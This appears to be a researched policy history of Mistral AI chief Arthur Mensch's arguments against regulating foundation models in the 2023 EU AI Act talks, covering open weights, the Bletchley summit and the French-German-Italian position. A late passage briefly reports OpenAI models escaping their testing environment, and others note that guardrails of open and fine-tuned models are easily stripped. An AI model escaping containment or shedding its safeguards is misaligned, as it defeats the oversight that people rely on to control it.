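# Arthur Mensch and the EU AI Act, October to December 2023

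## Mistral AI and the draft AI Act in October 2023

Arthur Mensch is a French AI researcher and the chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the last months of 2023 the European Union was finishing its AI Act, the world's first big legislative project on AI. Mensch argued in the press against the part covering foundation models, which are large AI models that are trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. He wanted the EU to regulate the uses of AI, not the underlying models. He also thought that talk of AI catastrophe was overdone and that companies should be free to publish their models for anyone to download. France, Germany and Italy took a similar position on the law that November, and the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December.

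Mensch, born in 1992, wrote a doctoral thesis on brain-imaging data and joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in late 2020. In 2022 he was one of four joint lead authors on *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), known in the field as "Chinchilla" after the model it introduced. The paper examines how a laboratory should use a fixed amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The laboratory can build a bigger model, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), or use more training text, measured in tokens (fragments of words). Compute is given by C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so with C fixed, doubling the model's size halves the text it can learn from.

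The team trained over 400 models to find the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes on each, and plotted the final error against size. For each budget, the error was lowest at a particular size, and the researchers tracked how that size changed as the budget grew. All three methods led to nearly the same conclusion, that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020 that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text, and most large models of the time were likewise built with more emphasis on size than on data. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, trained with the same compute, had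 70 billion parameters and used 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

A model a quarter of the size is also much cheaper to run. Developers have since gone well past the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they deliberately "overtrain" small models, spending more on training than the rule recommends to save money each time someone uses the model. Mensch's own company also started with small, cheap models.

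Mensch founded Mistral in the spring of 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both just left Meta. Mistral AI dates its founding to April and the arrival of its first employee to 5 June. Eight days later it had raised €105 million. The Irish Times' *Four-week-old AI start-up raises record €105m in European push* (2023), a reprinted Financial Times report, called this Europe's largest-ever seed round (a start-up's first funding from institutions) and valued the company at €240 million, including the new money. Mistral had no product, so the investors seem to have been backing the founders' experience. Antoine Moyroud of Lightspeed Venture Partners, which led the round, said that only 80 to 100 people in the world had that level of experience.

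The company also had ties to the French state. Bpifrance, the state-backed investment bank, invested alongside the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Cédric O, who had been digital minister under President Emmanuel Macron, was already advising the company. Mensch told the paper that Europe had to respond to the technology "both as a regulator, as a customer and an investor". By September he also had a formal channel to the government through a new committee on generative AI. Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité* (2023), a press release from the prime minister's office, lists both Mensch and O among the committee's fifteen members.

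### Mistral 7B and open weights

Mistral released its first product, Mistral 7B, on 27 September. It is a language model with 7.3 billion parameters, a tenth of Chinchilla's size. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), a technical paper that Mensch co-wrote, reports that the model beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's downloadable model, on every benchmark tested. On reasoning and comprehension, it performed like a Llama 2 model more than three times its size. The gain was smaller on factual knowledge, where it performed like a Llama 2 model 1.9 times its size, probably because a small model has less room to store facts. Mistral ran these tests itself, though it re-ran the rival models through the same pipeline instead of copying published scores. Mistral 7B was a very good small model, and the company presented it as "only a first step toward building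 the frontier models on our roadmap".

Unlike ChatGPT, Mistral 7B was released with open weights, meaning that anyone could download, run and modify the model. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has the file containing them needs only a fairly short program to run the model. At two bytes per number, the Mistral 7B file is about 15 gigabytes, and cruder rounding shrinks it to under four. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B*, the model's documentation page, accordingly lists the graphics memory required as between 4 and 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop can supply.

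Companies such as OpenAI sold access to their best models through a paid interface. Customers sent text to the company's servers and got text back, without access to the model's weights. The company could read the traffic, block certain requests, change the model or close the account. A company can do none of this once a customer has downloaded the model and runs it independently. A hospital could run Mistral 7B on its own machines and feed it patient records without sending them to anyone. A developer can fine-tune the model, changing its weights by training it further on new data, and can decide which requests it should refuse, if any. *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), a statement Mistral AI published with the release, advertised this last freedom, saying that developers could "customise the guardrails and the editorial tone they desire". The chat version came with no moderation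 mechanism.

A publisher cannot take a model back after releasing its weights. Mistral retired Mistral 7B in March 2025, but its documentation page still links to the weights, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use them, including commercially.

Mistral AI's case for open models was partly political and partly commercial. The company described an "emerging AI oligopoly" and offered open models as the alternative. It argued that outsiders could audit them for flaws, and predicted that open models would soon overtake closed ones for most purposes. It also planned to sell optimised models and hosting to businesses that had got used to the free models. People often call such models "open source", which slightly overstates their openness. Jiang and colleagues describe the architecture of Mistral 7B in detail but do not say what text Mistral trained it on.

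### From regulating uses to regulating models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), describes how the proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. The Commission wanted to ban a few outright, such as social scoring by governments. It classed others as high-risk, including exam scoring, robot-assisted surgery and the checking of travel documents. Suppliers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Spam filters and video games would face no new rules. Under this scheme, a general language model had no risk level of its own. If an application maker (a company that builds a product on someone else's model) turned one into a tool for grading exams, the requirements would apply to the grading tool.

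The 2021 text did not mention foundation models, as Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) pointed out in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*, an opinion piece they signed with eleven other AI specialists. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, started to fill this gap before ChatGPT was released. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) described how the Council's text changed. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, added an article stating that general-purpose AI did not, as such, fall under the law. Under the French presidency that followed, the Council instead applied some duties to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The Czech presidency went further and proposed applying all the high-risk duties to them. The French presidency had therefore moved the Council towards regulating general-purpose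 AI about a year and a half before the French government came out against binding rules for foundation models.

On 14 June 2023, the day after Mistral's funding round, Parliament voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a version of the Act with a new Article 28b, which placed duties directly on the makers of foundation models. According to Bengio and colleagues, who supported it, makers would have to manage and reduce risks, give companies further down the chain usable documentation, and have independent experts test their models before release and regularly afterwards. They thought it unfair to put nearly the whole burden on application makers, who would have to answer for the unreliability of a model they had not built.

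Makers of generative models would also need safeguards against illegal output. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), another law firm, noted that they would have to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Mistral would therefore have had to disclose something about its training data, the one part of its model it had kept private. Releasing the model for free would not by itself have exempted the company. Parliament exempted AI components under open-source licences, but Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) pointed out that the definition of a "provider" covered systems offered free of charge.

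### The trilogue of 24 October

An EU law of this kind passes only if Parliament and the Council adopt the same text. They usually agree on it in trilogues, closed negotiations with the Commission that the EU treaties do not mention. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) describes the procedure. The rapporteur, the member responsible for the file, leads Parliament's team, which works from a mandate. For the AI Act, that mandate was the text of 14 June. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency, Spain in the autumn of 2023, negotiates for the governments. Everyone works from a "four-column document", with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for compromise wording, which the negotiators revise during the talks. Staff handle technical points between the political meetings. Parliament and the Council must then each formally approve any deal. Members of Parliament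 may still propose amendments at that stage, but adopting one reopens the negotiation.

Parliament's negotiators report back to their committee, but the rules do not provide for publishing what the parties discuss. Outsiders following the AI Act therefore relied on leaks to specialist outlets such as Contexte and Euractiv, so most accounts of who had agreed to what in October 2023 are second-hand.

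The first AI Act trilogue took place on the evening of Parliament's vote. At the session of 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested a compromise on foundation models. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), relying on a newsletter that quoted Contexte, reported that all makers would follow basic practices such as documentation and testing, and some would face further requirements such as third-party audits. The fourth trilogue, on 24 October, ran into the night, and Table.Media's *Negotiators make progress on AI Act* (2023) quoted participants as calling it "very bumpy and sluggish". It still brought the sides closer. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported agreement on tiers, with stricter duties for "high-impact" models under a new AI Office at the Commission. Parliament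 had in effect given up on equal rules for every foundation model. It is less clear whether smaller models would carry light duties or almost none, since some accounts mention only the duties on the largest.

Nobody had settled what "high-impact" meant. Leaked options included a threshold for training compute and the number of users or business customers in the EU. Compute has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before releasing a model. The formula above gives about 6 × 10²³ operations for Chinchilla. But compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. Gopher and Chinchilla, which Mensch's own paper compared, used the same amount, so they would have fallen on the same side of any compute threshold, even though Chinchilla was clearly better.

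Taylor Wessing expected the stricter tier to apply mainly to the leading, mostly non-European companies. A 7-billion-parameter model was unlikely to count as high-impact. But Mistral had announced in September that it was "already training much larger models", so a tier for the largest models could apply to its future releases.

The negotiators set the next trilogue for 6 December, six weeks away, with nine technical meetings in between. Spain wanted to finish before handing the presidency to Belgium in January. European elections would follow in June 2024, and if the talks ran on too long, a new Parliament would have to take over the negotiations and the law might be long delayed or fail. This gave leverage to any large government that raised an objection late.

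### Brussels and London

*De Bruxelles à Londres, des voies concurrentes pour réguler l'IA* (Piquard, 2023), published in Le Monde on the day of the trilogue, compared the EU's approach with the competing approach of the British government, which was about to host a summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November. EU legislators were banning some uses of AI and attaching conditions to others, such as sorting CVs or granting bank loans. The British government was focusing on the most extreme risks. A draft of the summit declaration listed deliberate misuse, for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the loss of human control over an AI system. The British government spoke of "frontier" models, a term that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had used when they set up a trade association that year.

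The contrast was real, but by late October it was less sharp than the headline implied. The EU's negotiators were discussing a compute threshold, so they were also looking at the most powerful models, regardless of their use. Several European politicians saw no conflict. The French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, and the Commission's vice-president Věra Jourová both planned to attend the summit.

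Others distrusted the British agenda for different reasons. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, wanted binding rules. He told Piquard that large companies had an interest in talking about distant existential risks because it distracted from immediate problems. Yann LeCun, Meta's research chief, feared that a debate about future superintelligence would lead to limits on publishing models openly. He said the discussion was premature until someone had built a system approaching the intelligence of a cat.

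Adrienne Williams of DAIR, an AI ethics research organisation, regretted that negotiators had "diluted" Parliament's stricter rules for general-purpose models of all sizes. The French digital-industry lobby Numeum, by contrast, warned of a "carcan dangereux pour l'innovation" (a dangerous straitjacket for innovation). Piquard reported that Macron and Mistral AI saw the same risk, but he quoted nobody from Mistral. It is therefore unclear from his article whether the company objected only to Parliament's duties for every foundation model or also to the narrower version under discussion that evening.

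## What Mensch argued around the Bletchley summit

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and limited the agenda to the most advanced foundation models. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the summit as a substantive contribution to global governance but noted how far it had pushed long-term risks to the front of the discussion. According to Institut Montaigne's French policy report *Pour une autorité française de l’IA*, 28 countries, including France, agreed to identify and evaluate the risks of AI and to base their governance measures on those risks. Britain and the United States then concentrated on testing the largest models for dangers to national security, without imposing rules on them in advance.

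Mensch attended the summit six months after founding his company. Innovators Under 35's *Arthur Mensch* (2024) places him on the top riser of the group photograph, which also shows Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. There is no readily available record of anything he said at the summit, or of a French interview from those weeks. His arguments from that autumn come from an English-language conference, two American podcasts and a written statement. He repeated several of these arguments in French in 2026.

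### Catastrophic risk

The summit's premise was that misuse and loss of control were serious enough for governments to examine the models themselves. Mensch discussed these questions on 9 November on the American podcast No Priors, in the episode *Mistral 7B and the Open Source Revolution With Arthur Mensch* (2023). The episode notes show a little over two minutes on proposed limits on computing power, three on the threat of bioweapons and more than six on guardrails, but they don't include his answers.

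Mensch gave more of his reasoning in a second podcast, Midha and Mensch's *Safety in Numbers* (2023), which Andreessen Horowitz released on 11 December. The firm, an American venture-capital investor in Mistral, later published the core of the argument in Midha, Mensch and Ermon's *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (2024). Mensch said that "the battle is for the neutrality of the technology". He described a language model as a mathematical tool that people could use for good or bad purposes, and he saw no point in regulating something neutral in itself. On this view, laws on weapons and laboratories should deal with a person who uses a model to plan a biological attack, and the model is incidental.

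Governments do restrict some neutral things, though. Explosives and dangerous pathogens have legitimate uses, but states control who can get them because they make serious harm so much easier. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, made a similar point about guns in *Protect the EU AI Act*. It argued that limiting how a technology is developed and distributed can reduce the damage it does, even in the wrong hands. Whether a model should be treated like explosives or pathogens depends on how much more it helps someone do serious harm than a search engine and a library would. There was little public evidence either way at the time, so Mensch and the summit's organisers were mostly disagreeing about what to do before the evidence came in.

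Mensch made his clearest early statement on loss of control in April 2024, when he described American technology bosses' fascination with artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "very religious". AGI means AI that matches or outdoes people at nearly everything. He added that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in it (Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*). His remark is about other people's psychology and has little bearing on biological weapons, because a model could help with one dangerous laboratory procedure while being mediocre at most other things.

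IRIS's *Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023), a commentary from a French foreign-policy institute, questioned the motives behind the summit in more detail. It argued that the agenda suited the largest companies, which would rather have governments worry about the apocalypse than about faults in the models they were already selling. It also argued that a licensing system for frontier models would slow down smaller competitors, especially those publishing open models. Dragoș Tudorache had made a similar complaint in October, although, unlike Mensch, he wanted binding rules for foundation models.

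The suspicion was reasonable, since the big companies did have this interest. But Bengio, who had no model to sell, also took the extreme risks seriously. He campaigned that autumn for binding duties on foundation models, so his concern is hard to explain as a distraction from regulation. Mistral had a commercial interest too, because a rule limiting open release would have weakened its main selling point.

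### Open weights and the Mistral 7B dispute

Mistral had already faced this issue in practice. On 29 September, two days after Mistral 7B was released, the technology site 404 Media reported that the chatbot had remarkably few guardrails. The site based this on its own tests and on 178 questions and answers compiled by Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher. According to the extract in Slashdot's *$260 Million AI Startup Releases 'Unmoderated' Chatbot Via Torrent*, the model would readily discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing and give instructions for suicide.

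Mensch defended the release of Mistral 7B on 4 October at a start-up conference in London. Sifted put to him the criticism that the model gave detailed instructions for making a bomb, while ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama all refused (*It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe*, 2023). "It was not a mistake," he said. He argued that the best way to make AI safe was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it on what it should and should not answer. He said responsibility for distributing AI systems safely lay "with the application maker", though model companies were responsible for giving developers the tools to add guardrails.

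This argument has some merit. A filter suitable for a children's homework app would hinder a crime novelist or a suicide-prevention charity, and a company that builds one filter into the model has to guess what all of them need. 404 Media gave the example of Microsoft's Bing refusing to draw Julius Caesar. The 178 answers are also weak evidence of catastrophic risk, because they showed that the model did not refuse but not that anyone could learn something from it that was unavailable elsewhere.

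Mensch's defence works only if there is an application maker. Anyone with a good laptop could download Mistral 7B and ask it questions directly, with no company in between to add guardrails or answer for leaving them out.

Mistral had advertised outside scrutiny and competition as benefits of open weights at the launch. Mensch added independence, arguing that users of open weights would not rely on a supplier that could cut them off. The IRIS commentary also supported the competition argument, describing open source as the most direct way for Europe to get into the market. Mensch saw only benefits in open source, telling TIME for its 2024 profile of Mistral AI, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models." Mistral was less consistent and later kept some of its models closed, as Goldman (2025) notes in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*.

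Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, accepted much of the case for competition but disagreed about the risks. He published *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* on Verfassungsblog on 13 December 2023, just after the negotiators reached their deal. His example was Mistral's next open model, Mixtral 8x7B, which matched or beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on many benchmarks. Hacker argued that once models were powerful enough, the risks of full open release, such as malware and terrorist uses, outweighed the benefits. Anyone who can download a model can remove its safety layers quite easily, and developers sometimes do so by accident while adapting it for another use.

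He proposed banning the full open release of models above a certain level, at least until researchers found a way to build in safety features that last. The level might be 10²³ operations of training compute, or performance equal to GPT-3.5. Companies would host the stronger models on their own servers, where they could monitor use, and vetted researchers would get access to check them.

Hacker's strict proposal would in effect have stopped Mistral from publishing the kind of model that had made its name. Under the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model with 7.3 billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations at about 2.3 trillion training tokens. Mistral 7B may therefore have been close to the compute threshold or over it, depending on its token count, which Mistral's technical paper does not give. Mixtral would have crossed the performance threshold.

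His point about removable safeguards also partly supports Mensch. If a user can remove a filter in an afternoon, the decision that matters for serious misuse is whether to publish the weights at all. Releasing Mistral 7B without a filter would then have made little difference to determined abusers, although it did matter for careless developers and curious teenagers.

*National Institutions for AI Safety*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, mentioned research showing that customers could also remove the guardrails of GPT-3.5, a closed model, by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI could close suspicious accounts, but Mistral could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

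Hacker's proposal for vetted access would allow outside scrutiny without publishing the weights. It would not help a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines, or a European company that worries about depending on an American host. Privacy and independence of this kind come from having the weights, but so does the danger, so it is hard to provide the benefits without the danger.

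### The comparison with the C language

Mensch made his best-known argument in a mid-November statement that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog on the 16th. Discussing the part of the AI Act on foundation models, Mensch compared these models to C, a 1970s programming language that much of the world's basic software still uses. He had raised the idea at the October conference, where he described models as "middleware" and "almost as a programming language".

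Mensch began the statement by claiming that a foundation model is only the engine behind an application, and that legislators cannot regulate an engine before anyone has used it. He compared language models to C, arguing that both are ways to program computers, though language models work at a higher level of abstraction. People can write malware in C, but instead of regulating C, governments regulate its use by banning malware and strengthening networks against it. Mensch concluded of language models that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

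Taken literally, that rules out the narrower, two-tier scheme as well as Parliament's duties for every model. Piquard's October article had left this point open. The French, German and Italian governments made a closely related argument within days.

The comparison holds well for the ordinary risks that the 2021 draft of the Act was meant to address. The same model can grade exams, sort CVs or write birthday poems, but only the first two uses can deprive someone of a university place or a job. Testing the model alone reveals little about whether the exam grading is fair, because fairness also depends on the instructions, the marking scheme and whether a teacher checks the result.

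Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, made the same argument in April 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). He wrote that model creators, like developers of web browsers and word processors, cannot guarantee that nobody will ever use their products harmfully. He argued that if the law made model creators liable for such use, only big companies with large legal teams would dare to build general-purpose tools.

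The phrase "higher level of abstraction" is a problem for the argument because the higher the level, the less the user needs to know. A programmer working in C has to tell the computer what to do, and the language supplies no knowledge of how to break into a network. Someone who asks a language model for the same program can leave much of that to the model. This is why the summit's organisers worried about people without expertise gaining dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute objected on these grounds, writing that few other products can provide instructions for making malware or weapons.

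The engine is also an awkward example. Aviation regulators certify engines separately from the aircraft because a manufacturer that buys an engine can hardly be expected to find every fault in it.

Something similar applies to language models. If the training data is biased, the Institute argued, products built on the model will discriminate more, whatever their developers do. An application maker can add a filter or check the answers, but usually cannot see the training data or trace a fault to its cause. Hacker argued on economic grounds that fixing an error once in the model costs less than fixing it separately in a thousand products. Lawyers and economists generally want to place a duty on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply.

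Open weights weaken this objection a little, because a company that has them can retrain the model to correct some faults, which a customer paying for access may be unable to do. But Mistral did not publish its training data, so even its users had to infer the causes of faults from the model's behaviour.

Mensch replied to this in 2024 on another American podcast, Unsupervised Learning, in the episode *CEO and Co-Founder of Mistral Arthur Mensch on the Next Frontiers*. According to a machine-made summary on TubeGraph, he said regulators should press application makers to show that their products work safely. Those companies would then demand models they could control and verify, putting "second order pressure" on the model makers. He thought this would also help competition, because application makers would choose whichever model gave them the most control. He considered rules based on training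 compute "ill-directed" by comparison, and said large firms could use an "army of lawyers" to shape them.

Mensch's mechanism works well for faults that hurt the application maker, so it covers most everyday products. A bank whose chatbot misquotes interest rates will complain to its supplier, and will switch if nothing improves, provided that it can tell which models are better and has several to choose from. The mechanism is much weaker against harm to outsiders, and does little to prevent the misuse that the summit was about. Nobody who downloads a model to write malware wants it to be safer, and no customer's complaint reaches the model maker.

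The two sides also disagreed about cost. Hacker cited a study that put compliance at roughly 1% of development costs for models trained with 10²⁴ operations, which he thought Mistral could afford. Mensch later more or less agreed about his own company, calling the finished Act "perfectly manageable for us" in an interview quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024).

In May 2026 he told a committee of inquiry of the French National Assembly that Mistral employed five compliance staff, out of about a thousand employees, to deal with EU rules on data, copyright and AI. He worried that new founders might look at the same rules and leave for the United States. According to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said regulation favours big companies more in technology than elsewhere. The 1% cost is an average for a fairly large model, so it doesn't show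 how heavy the burden is for a company of ten people.

### Later evidence and Mensch's remarks in 2026

The evidence on biological weapons has weakened Mensch's position since 2023, though by less than some warnings imply. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay written soon afterwards, took this as a reason to ask when open release becomes too dangerous. Anthropic's statement was a precaution, not a finding that the model gave such help. But the publisher of an equally capable open model could not keep in place the extra safeguards that Anthropic could apply on its own servers.

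Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, discussed the more direct evidence in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. On a test of practical virology questions, human experts scored 22% in their own specialities and the best AI models scored about 45%. But most studies of whether models help novices had found little meaningful benefit. Moulange was more concerned about people with scientific training, for whom the evidence of real help was growing.

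He also pointed to work by a Microsoft team, Wittmann and colleagues, on open-weight biology tools. The team used freely available protein-design software to redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening programs often missed them, and then helped to improve the screening. These tools are specialised, so the result is only weak evidence about a chatbot like Mistral 7B, but it makes it hard to claim that open release carries no risk.

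Loss of control is also less hypothetical than it was in 2023. OpenAI has admitted that two of its models escaped from their testing environment, as Sebastian Mallaby mentioned in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*. That is far from a catastrophe, but it is a small version of what the Bletchley delegates had in mind.

Mensch's case for independence has become easier to make. At a Paris conference covered in RAISE Summit's *Who Controls AI* (2026), he argued that open models let countries own and adapt their technology instead of renting it. A few weeks earlier, he had admitted the main drawback, writing that Mistral did "not yet own the best language models", as The Next Web reported. He also had more support. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* noted that some of Silicon Valley's biggest firms had signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI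 in mid-2026, which complicates the idea that large companies as a group want safety rules to suppress open models.

His view of catastrophic risk hardened. On 20 February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Le Monde and the radio station France Inter asked him about recent warnings from Sam Altman and from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Altman had suggested an international body for AI modelled on the atomic energy agency, and Amodei had written about biological weapons. "These are mostly distraction tactics," Mensch replied, in Le Monde's *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks* (2026). He said that extreme risks were "still science fiction" and that the real near-term danger was massive influence on how people think and vote. He added that the same people who talked about extreme risks had the tools to exert that influence.

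Political manipulation is a serious concern, and if a few companies controlled the most popular assistants, they would be well placed to attempt it. But a government can worry about election interference and biological weapons at the same time, and the French government had already agreed at Bletchley to evaluate AI's risks.

Mensch later applied his division of responsibility to defence. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said of military customers in May 2026, in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). Earlier that month, he had told the National Assembly that the armed forces had a democratic legitimacy that a company lacked, and that Mistral's duty was to advise them on how reliable its tools were. This is consistent with what he said about application makers in 2023.

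His answer on cybersecurity at that hearing is harder to reconcile with the rest. A deputy asked about Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security holes in software. Mensch said that one of his American competitors was very good at "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing). He said that these abilities had been rising steadily for six months at every company, and that Mistral's own models could find all the vulnerabilities Mythos was said to have found. He used this to argue that France needed to control the technology itself, since it could not let an American model scan the army's code.

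If Mensch was right about Mistral's models, the capability was real and spreading quickly, and the fear was more than marketing. It would also matter a great deal whether he meant models that Mistral lets anyone download.

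## The French, German and Italian position and Cédric O's role

The compromise that negotiators had begun to shape on 24 October lasted about two weeks. At a Council working-party meeting around 9 November, officials from several large member states, led by France, Germany and Italy, opposed any rules for foundation models. They also rejected the two-tier scheme that Spain had been working on as Council president. Parliament's representatives left the next talks early. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, dates the deadlock to 10 November and says the scheme would have required two kinds of checks on "high-impact" models. Testers would try to get around a model's safeguards before release, and outside auditors would look for bias and security problems in the model and its data afterwards.

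France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half the EU's population. Under the Council's voting rules, four governments representing more than 35% of the population can block a law, so the three needed only one ally to block the AI Act. The next trilogue was less than four weeks away.

### The joint paper and its critics

The three governments soon proposed an alternative in an informal joint paper, which Reuters saw and Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) covered on 20 November. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would write a model card explaining how its model works, what it can do and what its limits are. An AI governance body could help with guidelines and check how companies used the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but governments could introduce them later if companies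 broke the code. The commitments would cover both large and small providers.

The governments justified this by arguing that AI's "inherent risks lie in the application" and not in the technology. Mensch had made the same argument that week when he compared language models to the C programming language.

"Mandatory self-regulation" is close to a contradiction. Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, asked how a rule could be mandatory without any means of enforcing it. He overstated the problem when he claimed that there would be no external check, since the governance body might have checked the model cards. But a company that had missed a fault in its model would leave it off the card, and an inspector reading the card would probably miss it too. Under Parliament's version, independent experts would have tested the model itself.

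Covering small providers was a good deal for Mistral, though it looks odd for governments that wanted to protect start-ups. The company would have had to write model cards straight away, which is cheap, but its larger future models would have escaped the audits planned for the upper tier.

Fourteen AI specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, replied in Le Monde on 27 November. They thought it very uncertain that companies would follow a voluntary code, and they argued that the French position would hurt French industry. Aircraft, car and energy companies had built their success on making critical functions dependable. The specialists warned that this success would be at risk if those companies were solely responsible for models that even the designers didn't fully understand. They also warned that smaller firms would become dependent on the most powerful model makers. They thought binding rules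 would help European developers like Mistral, because customers in Europe and abroad would see compliance as a "label de confiance" (a mark of trust).

The point about liability is strong, and the joint paper did not really address it. The argument for a mark of trust is more speculative, since the mark helps a start-up only if customers will pay for it. Mensch could hardly dismiss the idea, though. He later argued that application makers would push model companies towards safety by choosing the models they could best control. Independent test results would help them choose.

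On 28 November another group of experts warned the German government in a letter that people would see an AI Act without foundation models as a "historic failure". Bareis made a similar case a week later, arguing that the three governments were moving compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of small firms and public agencies. He counted Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha among those big companies, which was an exaggeration in Mistral's case because it had only 22 employees. But his argument about costs also applies to small developers, since Mistral's customers couldn't inspect its training data either.

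### What the three governments stood to gain

Aleph Alpha was the nearest German equivalent of Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counts twelve meetings between the company and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Aleph Alpha met Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also met the whole cabinet as a guest at its August retreat. LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, obtained the company's lobbying papers. Aleph Alpha had asked the government to regulate applications but not models, which became the German position.

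Twelve meetings in six months is remarkable access for a start-up, but it is harder to show that the company supplied the argument. The Commission's 2021 draft already sorted AI by use, and much of the industry was defending that approach. German officials also had their own motives. As early as April 2023, an internal economy ministry memo recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because the media were paying so much attention to it. Wissing presented the joint paper as a matter of national ambition, saying Germany had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide".

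The three governments had been coordinating before the November breakdown. In October their officials met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. After the meeting, Habeck called for "innovation-friendly" rules that included general-purpose AI.

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French digital minister, told the Senate that France was behind the American technology giants and needed to get ahead on AI. While the government was negotiating Mistral's obligations under the Act, a public bank, Bpifrance, owned part of the company. Bpifrance invested in both of Mistral's 2023 funding rounds and would not disclose how much, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*.

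Italy's interest is the least clear. It had no model developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha, and many of its companies would have been customers, whom Bengio and colleagues expected to lose out. Italian ministers may have cared more about industrial cooperation with France and Germany than about foundation models, but this is a guess.

### Cédric O's stake and the accusation in the Senate

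Mistral also had a co-founder, Cédric O, who had served in the French government. He was a founding member of Macron's party, En Marche, and treasurer of Macron's 2017 presidential campaign, according to a biography from the Prairie Institute, a Paris AI research centre. He then advised Macron and the prime minister on digital affairs, and was secretary of state for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. He helped to set up Mistral eleven months after leaving office.

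The most authoritative account of O's role is the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of his sworn testimony on 13 May 2026 to a committee of inquiry on digital dependence. The chairman, Philippe Latombe, introduced him as a co-founder who held his Mistral shares through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and who had advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. O didn't dispute this, and said he had co-founded Mistral. Mensch, testifying a day earlier, had named only Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix as his co-founders (Assemblée nationale). The Prairie Institute calls O a "non-executive co-founder", which probably explains why Mensch didn't name him.

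No public primary document gives the size of O's stake. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that the shares "reportedly" earned him €23 million. That is more likely their value on paper than money he had received, since he would have had to sell the shares to receive it. A stake worth €23 million would have been nearly a tenth of Mistral at its June 2023 valuation of €240 million, or about 1% at its December valuation of roughly €2 billion. The smaller share is much more plausible for someone who didn't work there full time. Either way, O stood to gain personally if the AI Act turned out well for Mistral.

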